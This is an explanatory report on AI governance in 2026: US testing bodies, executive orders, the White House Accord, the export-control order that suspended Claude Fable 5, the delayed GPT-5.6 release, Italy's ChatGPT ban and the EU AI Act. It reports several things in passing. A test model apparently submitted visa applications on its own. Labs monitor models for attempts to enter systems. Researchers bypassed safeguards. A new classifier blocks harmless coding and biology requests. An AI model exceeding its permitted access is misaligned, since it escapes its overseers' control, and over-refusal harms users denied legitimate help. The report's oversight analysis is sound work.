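CAISI may also affect labs through their customers. It is helping the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to evaluate models before officials use them, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. A lab could lose sales if its model does badly. However, the two agencies want the government to adopt AI faster, so the programme may bring labs more revenue than it costs them.

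### The instruction to stop publishing

In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented a new executive order. A Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, attributes this to unnamed sources. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials saw the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluation, and complained that a new group would duplicate CAISI's work.

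OpenAI argued to officials that CAISI was important and should keep its power, which suggests that the company did not expect the centre to delay its products much. It may instead have feared that the alternative would be worse, since analysts told the Journal that labs might have to change their release plans if security officials could judge a model too risky. Sacks warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment, whoever ran it.

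CAISI was still not publishing its reviews in November, according to the Associated Press, although members of Congress had started asking why in August. It also had no permanent head. The White House had removed one director in April within days of hiring him, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the government had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the office could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think the arrangement might bring the centre more money and prominence. The centre does still publish on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is draft guidance, on which the centre invited comments, about measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task.

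The instruction created a crude test of whether published reviews had been slowing American labs. If they had, the labs should have sped up once the reviews stopped. Claude Fable 5.2's record score in November is consistent with this, but only very weak evidence for it. In the same months, the government blocked one model and asked for a delay to another, and some labs voluntarily paused work, so any effect of the missing reviews would be impossible to isolate.

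Two proposals in Congress would make CAISI harder to sideline. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, Transformer reports. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and let CAISI administer the licensing of outside auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

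### Thirty days instead of ninety

The executive order behind the instruction to CAISI began as a more demanding draft, which Politico published on 22 May 2026. According to PPC Land, the draft would have given the government a 90-day window to review frontier models before release. Trump had planned to sign it but pulled out after objections from the industry and from Sacks. On 21 May he said the US was leading China and everyone else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

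Trump signed a milder order on 2 June. It asks companies to give the government access to their models up to 30 days before wider release, mainly so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare for new kinds of cyberattack. The physicist and former energy official Steven Koonin notes in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that the order forbids anyone to interpret it as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that Politico saw the shorter window as the industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight.

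A 30-day review delays a release by a month at most, and by the full month only if the lab was otherwise ready to release the model on the day it handed it over. A lab that shares the model while still running its own final tests may lose no time. The shorter window removed up to two months of possible release delay. Neither version would have directly delayed the development of capabilities.

White House officials went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. Goryachev (2026) describes its terms in a consultant's blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. Companies that submit a model get protection for their intellectual property, and the government must meet requirements for confidentiality and guarding against insiders. A classified threshold determines which models the framework is meant for. The White House declined to publish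 the framework and CAISI no longer publishes its reviews, so outsiders have had almost no evidence for judging how well it works. They cannot see how many models companies have submitted, or whether a review has ever led a company to wait.

The framework is also an imperfect test of advice alone. Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, his government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5. Labs have known since then that if they decline a voluntary review, the government might respond with an order. If they now submit models on time and wait for the answer, it may be because they fear compulsion.

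### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and attempts to get into systems they should not enter. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an external auditor checks it, and an independent board committee reviews compliance. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and described the approach as self-policing.

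Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing the White House had released by then gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated", but named no penalty. They commissioned the president's science advisers to report on risks and planned a system for labs to warn the government early about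 hacks and jailbreaks. They did not discuss new laws or rules.

The warning may have more influence than the task force's formal powers alone would give it. One of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. A lab that ignores his advice has some reason to worry about what he might do as FTC chair.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the task force set when it met the six companies on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards in place, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then. The Associated Press noted that in early November the administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor compliance.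 The new dates give it something to check for the first time.

The last of these deadlines falls four months after the signing. If the recent trend continues, the frontier score on Epoch AI's index would rise by almost five points in that time. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra before any of the deadlines.

The accord doesn't limit compute or research, so there is little reason to expect it to delay capabilities. An auditor could still slow a lab by finding that its controls don't work during training, if the company then chose to stop and repair them. The first auditors have barely started or haven't yet been hired, so it is too early to know whether this will happen.

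### Evaluators inside a lab

Some labs have let outsiders see more than a finished model. The best-known case is METR's access at Anthropic, which one reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's pacing proposals called the only demonstrated example of an outside evaluator with roughly an employee's access. By November, OpenAI also had evaluators whom Zvi called "somewhat embedded".

This kind of access could reveal what a pre-release test would miss, such as a dangerous model that a lab uses only internally, like Agent-3 in *AI 2027*. An evaluator inside the company would also be well placed to notice if the lab stopped following its own safety rules.

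The same reader objected that the access is voluntary and that Anthropic can revoke it. A company may cooperate while an evaluator's findings do it little harm, then restrict access when an audit would interfere with training. Someone replied that the companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report had been free to redact findings and to leave. If this is right, evaluators lose access just when they have something important to report, and a lab's past cooperation is weak evidence of how it would behave then.

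Banking offers an alternative, because examiners have a legal right of access. They can arrive unannounced, and a bank can't really refuse them. The reply to a reader's objection was that evaluators have already shown that deep access is technically feasible, and lawmakers only need to take the decision to grant it away from the company.

Koonin doubts that the comparison with banks holds. Supervisors have leverage over a bank because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, none of which an AI lab needs. He argues that a lab that found supervision intolerable could relocate, spread its work across several countries or publish its models openly. He still sees value in examiners who have confidential access to a lab's records and can require it to reduce a risk, provided nobody expects them to restrain development in the rest of the world.

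Koonin's argument about relocation seems overstated for a frontier lab. Such a company depends on enormous data centres, and most of the world's AI compute is in the US. Moving its headquarters abroad would not move the chips in those data centres, and the US government could restrict the export of new ones. His argument is stronger for smaller developers that rent their computing power.

Withdrawing consent also draws scrutiny. If METR suddenly left Anthropic, journalists and regulators would want to know why, and so would investors, since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. This gives the company a reason to keep its evaluators even when their findings are awkward. But the reason is weaker if a company can narrow access gradually, for example by leaving one new project out of an evaluation, because outsiders may never notice.

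A legal right of access could discourage voluntary cooperation. Labs now volunteer models with the safeguards removed, but a company whose lawyers expected every finding to become evidence against it might give examiners only what the law required. A sensible law might therefore guarantee a minimum of access and leave room for labs to offer more. Even then, examiners could not make a lab slow down unless they had the power to stop a training run or a regulator was willing to act on their reports.

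### Earlier promises and what labs did

Voluntary commitments have a longer record than embedded evaluators, and that record is mixed. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments at the Biden White House, and others signed later. The commitments included testing models inside and outside the company before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

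Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared these promises with what 16 companies had publicly disclosed, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, so their actual security may be better than their scores.

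The promise of outside testing did lead to lasting practice at the main labs, as CAISI's 40 evaluations show. It was also fairly easy to keep, because a company can let a government institute test its model for a few weeks and still release it on schedule.

A promise to stop demands much more of a company. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. It removed this pledge from its safety policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Several rivals were close by then, so this condition was likely to apply.

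Anthropic's reasoning matches the economists' models of a race, but the old pledge may still have been useful, because a company that promises to pause has a reason to prepare safeguards early so that it never has to. Still, a government that relied on the pledge as a brake would have lost it when competition made a pause most damaging to the company, because the company could drop the pledge without anyone's permission.

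Koonin similarly observes that nations comply with treaties when doing so requires little sacrifice and defect otherwise. On the evidence so far, this describes labs reasonably well too. It suggests that a government should expect voluntary commitments to produce testing and documents, but not count on them for delay.

### Looking for a slowdown

Labs could change their behaviour before a law passes if they expect one, and that expectation has probably grown. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections. He thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass. But Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even a united Democratic party would need about 40 Republicans in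 the House and 11 in the Senate.

Readers of the AI Futures Project disagree about how soon a law could take effect. One estimates that an enforceable rule would take four to six years, including the time to set up an agency and consult the public. Another replies that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. A lab that believes the first estimate has little reason to slow down now. The new Congress has not yet met, so labs have had no time to show which reader they believe.

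No measured slowdown in frontier AI can be traced to advice alone. The documented effects of advice are safeguard repairs, some very quick, and more testing before release. The closest to an exception is OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But that request came in the same summer as the binding order against Fable 5, so the company could easily have read it as more than advice, and CAISI had only a minor role.

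Advice could still have a small effect that Epoch AI's index is too noisy to show. Testers could have caused several delays of two or three weeks without anyone noticing. A much larger effect, such as a lab halting its research for half a year because of a report, would be hard to hide, and there is no sign of one.

The sceptics are therefore probably right that advice does not delay AI capabilities, but partly wrong about its other effects. Advice has made some models safer to release and may have delayed a few releases by days or weeks. For it to slow research, a lab would have to accept a real loss while its competitors carried on, and Anthropic's change of policy in February shows how reluctant even a cautious company is to promise that.

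## The US orders and requests that held back models in June and July 2026

In June 2026 the US government held back the newest models of two leading labs. Anthropic received a legal order restricting Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a nonbinding request to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Both companies complied, so the cases allow a rare comparison between a binding order and a request.

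### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped the company spend thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none of them found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

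Soon afterwards, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of those safeguards. Accounts of what happened next conflict. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find.

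At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model in the US or abroad. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer suing the government.

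The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking location would not have been enough, because US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. A French engineer working in Chicago, for example, would have been barred from using the models. Many people also use models through other software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a company's internal tools might pass a foreign employee's requests to Fable 5 automatically.

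If the order had covered only users in certain countries, it might have been enforceable by location, and most customers could have kept access. How many people lost the model therefore depended on the order's wording as well as its legal force.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

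It is not entirely clear what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions lifted. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that officials had not explained which changes persuaded them. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

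The government may also have wanted time to strengthen its own defences. The official quoted by Axios on 12 June said the model had to stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their defences, which could take a few weeks. If that was the main reason, a faster repair by Anthropic might not have brought Fable 5 back much sooner.

### GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The White House's request to Anthropic that spring concerned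 a model that selected partners were already using.

OpenAI started a limited preview the next day. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the company gave officials the names of prospective customers and received feedback on them. The Next Web (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the government was approving access customer by customer. According to The Stack, Bloomberg also reported that 20 partners had received access through Amazon's cloud service.

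OpenAI complied but objected publicly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. It accepted the restriction as the best way to reach a wider release within weeks.

CAISI then did more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios (*Scoop*) that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official, who also spoke to Axios for the report, disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions about releases rested entirely with the companies.

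OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*.

The request probably delayed the release by about two weeks. Roytburg and Nolan reported that people would spend two more weeks testing the safeguards before the launch. If OpenAI would have waited for those tests anyway, the request caused little delay. The delay would be longer than 13 days if officials had persuaded the company before 26 June to postpone the launch.

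### Lost access, safeguards and revenue

The order blocked public access to Fable 5 for about 18 days, and the request delayed public access to GPT-5.6 for almost as long, 13 days. The order was more disruptive because it removed a product that businesses had already started to use. It also cut off Mythos 5's trusted partners for two weeks, while OpenAI's approved partners could use GPT-5.6 throughout the preview.

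Users still bore some of the loss after Fable 5 returned. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes complaints from users who found coding more restricted and could not get answers to basic biology questions.

The benefit to security is harder to judge. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable 5, and found that all of them could reproduce the only attack demonstration in Amazon's report. It also said that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If both claims are accurate, blocking the technique added little protection. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published the assessment behind its order.

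Neither company is known to have published a figure for lost revenue. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so some customers presumably switched to Opus 4.8 and kept paying. Others may have moved to a competitor. OpenAI's loss was probably smaller, because it could still sell its earlier models and had no existing GPT-5.6 customers.

Anthropic's planned stock-market listing was a larger financial concern. Fortune (2026) pointed to the risk that the government could switch off the company's models whenever it wanted. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It expected regulators to look closely at how the company disclosed the new risk. The order did not prevent the listing, which went ahead in November, though it may have affected the share price.

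### Research inside the labs

Lutnick's letter went further than a ban on public release because it also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 without a licence. This lasted until 26 June, so the order partly restricted internal deployment for two weeks.

In its public statements about the order, Anthropic did not say how many researchers were affected or whether their American colleagues kept using the models. As a hypothetical example, if half of the researchers lost the newest model for 14 days, and it normally made them 20% more productive than its predecessor did, the company would have lost a little over one day of research. If that half had stopped work completely, the loss would have been a week.

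A longer order could do more damage. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that, on a broad reading, the government's reasoning could require licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems. A lab with many foreign researchers might then have to keep them away from their own projects, which could delay new capabilities even if the order didn't mention training.

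Both labs also diverted staff. Anthropic sent senior technical employees to Washington the weekend after the order, according to Fortune (2026). Safety testing also took a little computing power. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI used the equivalent of just over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100, an older chip, to search automatically for ways around its safeguards. About a thousand A100s could do this in a month, and a frontier lab has far more computing power.

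Capability scores can't show whether the next models were delayed. Even if all frontier research had stopped for 18 days, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have fallen only about 0.7 points below trend, a gap too small to detect with the index.

The labs' own statements are more informative. When OpenAI objected to the restricted preview, it mentioned the people who would have to wait for the model but not a delay to its research. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but did not claim that training would stop. Both companies were trying to influence an administration worried about competition with China, so slower research would have been a useful argument. Their silence does not prove that research was unaffected, since a lab might not want its rivals or investors to know that it had fallen behind.

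The chief executive of MagicPath AI, a software company, wrote at GPT-5.6's public launch that he had been testing the model for months. OpenAI's researchers could therefore have used at least an early version well before the White House made its request.

Outside researchers may also have lost something, but Fable 5 was a poor tool for building frontier AI because, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic had designed it to give worse answers to questions about how to build powerful AI models. The order and the request delayed access by weeks but probably delayed capabilities by a few days at most.

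### Legal authority

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce uses these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. The Anthropic letter was unusual because it covered every foreign national in the world.

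Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is an export regulation that allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason for acting. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the concern some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using the export regulation to require a licence for foreigners from every country.

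Much of the dispute is about whether using a model over the internet is an export. The customer sends a request and gets an answer, but the model stays on the company's servers. Commerce advised in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. When the letter arrived, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown argues that the bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

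The government's best reply may be that Fable 5's answers could themselves be dangerous. If a model writes working attack code for a foreign intelligence agency, the agency gains something valuable even though the model never leaves its server. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce may have been trying to control this kind of output rather than AI models in general. That claim would be narrower, but the order covered every use of the two models, including translation and ordinary office work.

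On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked Lutnick whether he had followed the Act's requirements for public notice and consultation with other agencies. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), asked too whether he had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, confirmed at a congressional hearing that no interagency review had taken place. He said is-informed letters don't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). This only partly answers the four members, because they had asked about the earlier step of identifying the models as an emerging technology that Commerce could control.

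A court could have settled some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that the order exceeded both export law and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows presidents to restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency. Mayer Brown's account says Lutnick's letter does not rely on emergency powers, so export law would probably have decided the case. But Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped its suit after Fable 5 returned. Commerce can therefore use the same argument again, with no ruling against it.

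Using the Defense Production Act to keep a model off the market would also be legally uncertain, because the Act's main powers let the government direct what companies produce and who receives it first. The Defense Secretary had threatened Anthropic with the Act earlier in the year. The Biden administration had used it to make labs report safety tests, a requirement that Trump rescinded on his first day back in office.

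In November, Commerce issued a rule claiming a similar power over remote access to chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises the same doubt about whether Congress had given Commerce the authority.

### Licensing without published rules

Trump's executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, but critics argued that the government was now licensing them anyway. Roytburg and Nolan quoted Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, describing "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, complained that the informal system had no consistent rules or firm limits on government power.

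Anthropic and OpenAI had no rules setting out what they had to prove, how long officials could take or how to appeal, as they would have had under an ordinary licensing law. The four members of Congress had to ask Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. Critics also worried that officials could favour one company over another, a natural concern given Anthropic's long dispute with the Pentagon.

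OpenAI did not need a licence to release GPT-5.6 on 26 June, since no law prevented it, but officials' statements make the request look less voluntary. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in Trump's order. OpenAI complied only two weeks after the order against Fable 5, so its compliance is little evidence of how labs would respond to a government that could only make requests.

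Unclear rules can also make delays longer, because a company that doesn't know how long a review will take must allow extra time or risk announcing a product it can't sell. The investor Mark Pincus similarly complained in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". The framework that officials completed in August might have solved this problem, but Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the public still didn't know which models it covered.

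David Sacks objected more broadly, arguing that America was in a race and would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Axios also cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best US models on cybersecurity. If those results are right, holding back American models did less to keep hacking tools from attackers than officials had hoped, and it gave customers a reason to try Chinese models.

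Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, suggested that holding back one lab's model could slow AI progress more broadly by reducing the pressure on other labs. He thought labs improve so quickly partly because they keep overtaking each other. This effect could matter if restrictions became routine, but there was little sign of it that summer. Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's lab, both released updated models in the week that GPT-5.6 came out.

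Even on the day it received the order, Anthropic repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set by law. Such a law would make this power more predictable but not necessarily weaker. A regulator with clear authority might block deployments more often than officials who expect a lawsuit.

No similar order against another model appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is only modest evidence of restraint, because Commerce doesn't publish is-informed letters. The public would notice if a popular model disappeared, but might never hear about a letter on an unreleased one. Officials may also need such orders less now that labs show them models before release, since a lab can quietly move its launch date if officials object.

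## Standing rules, national bans and chip export controls

The US restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 lasted less than three weeks. Other rules have applied for months or years, often in one country but not in its neighbours. Researchers can therefore compare people or companies under a rule with similar ones outside it. These comparisons measure either how late a product arrived or what people lost by not having it. Only the controls on AI chips offer much evidence about capabilities.

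### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline for a few days after discovering that some users could see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. According to DataGuidance's *Italy*, the authority thought OpenAI had violated five articles of the GDPR. In its final decision, the Garante (2024) recalled that ChatGPT had also lacked an age filter, although OpenAI intended it for people over 13.

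The order temporarily limited OpenAI's processing of personal data about people in Italy. Although it didn't directly regulate access to the product, a chatbot can hardly answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy, according to IRIS Merlin, a database of European media law. Ignoring the order could have led to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of OpenAI's worldwide sales, as Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*.

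The ban lasted four weeks, from 31 March to 28 April. OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people object to that use, let them correct or erase false information about themselves, and ask users in Italy to confirm their age. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and had to rely on consent or "legitimate interest". A plan for stricter age checks and a public information campaign could follow later.

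OpenAI restored the service only 17 days after receiving this list. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that the company gave all European users a form to keep their chats out of training, so one country's order changed the product across the continent. But none of the nine measures required OpenAI to stop training, delete a model or retrain one. The block applied only to connections from Italy, so researchers at the company's American offices kept their tools. The ban interrupted the use of a finished product and probably didn't delay capabilities.

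### The cost of four weeks without ChatGPT

The ban came without warning and applied only to Italy, so economists treated it as a natural experiment. Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same weeks. If Italian programmers' output fell by 3% while French output rose by 2%, the estimated effect of the ban would be a fall of about 5%. This estimate is reasonable as long as output in the two countries would have moved together without the ban.

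Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, tracked 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, measured by how often developers started projects, saved changes to code and proposed changes to other people's projects. Over four weeks, that amounts to a little over one working day per developer. Their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code increased by 9.6%.

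Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban and found a different result. They compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban began and the four after. Experienced developers produced about as much as before, with small losses on routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers did more and better work without ChatGPT, and in the first two working days of the ban they were about 10% more likely to produce anything. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been spending time on wrong answers from ChatGPT that they could not easily spot.

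The two studies disagree about beginners, since Bonabi and colleagues find that beginners gain the most productivity from ChatGPT. The length of the study period may explain part of this. Programmers can spend the first week finishing work already under way, and the lack of help slows them only when they start the next task. Four days is also a short enough period for chance to affect the results a lot. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), emphasised a brief drop in software releases and then a quick recovery, and the conclusion about beginners came with the later analysis. The longer study is probably the better guide to a ban of several weeks.

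Both studies may understate the loss because the ban was easy to get around. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, also stayed available. Bonabi and colleagues checked for such substitutes and concluded that these had little effect on the results.

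The estimated effect on share prices is much larger. Bertomeu and colleagues compared Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could do or assist to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The more exposed Italian companies lost about 9% of their value relative to the others during the ban, and small and young companies lost the most. Two other measures of exposure gave losses of 6.8% and 8.7%. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

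Four weeks without a chatbot can't directly explain a loss of 9%. A company valued at 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.5% of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. Either investors feared something longer lasting, such as tighter AI regulation in Italy, or the estimate is partly noise. Bertomeu and colleagues favour the first explanation because prices did not notably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. If they are right, a short ban can be expensive mainly because investors expect longer-lasting effects.

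Financial analysts provide a cleaner test because those inside and outside Italy covered the same companies. Analysts in Italy used less AI and published fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, as Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues report in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, the peer-reviewed version of their study. Mirova, an asset manager, summarises the results as a 10.9% fall in the likelihood of a forecast and a 29% fall in how often analysts issued them.

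These figures all describe a 2023 chatbot and its customers. AI now does far more of a programmer's work, so a similar ban in 2026 would probably harm users more.

### The EU AI Act

Italy could act within days because the GDPR already gave the Garante the power to do so. The EU's AI Act took much longer. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the original text had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those rules during negotiations. The Act took over three years to pass, as the Centre for Future Generations notes in *The closing window for AI governance*, and entered into force in August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the power to fine them began on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

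All developers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The Act adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, developers of these riskier models must test how they behave under attack, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

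None of these duties sets a waiting period or requires a lab to get the Commission's approval before it releases a model. They also don't limit a lab's compute or how quickly it may improve its models. Constantin observes that when Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, much of what he asked for had been law in Europe for a year. If those duties had noticeably slowed the labs, Amodei would have had less reason to make the call.

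The new powers are stronger. Besides fining a developer, the Commission can evaluate a model and restrict access to it in the EU (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The power to restrict access is probably the greater threat, because the maximum fine of 3% of turnover equals about eleven days of sales for a large lab. However, the team that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

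So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, had found the office very cooperative until then. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he describes the requests as more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests.

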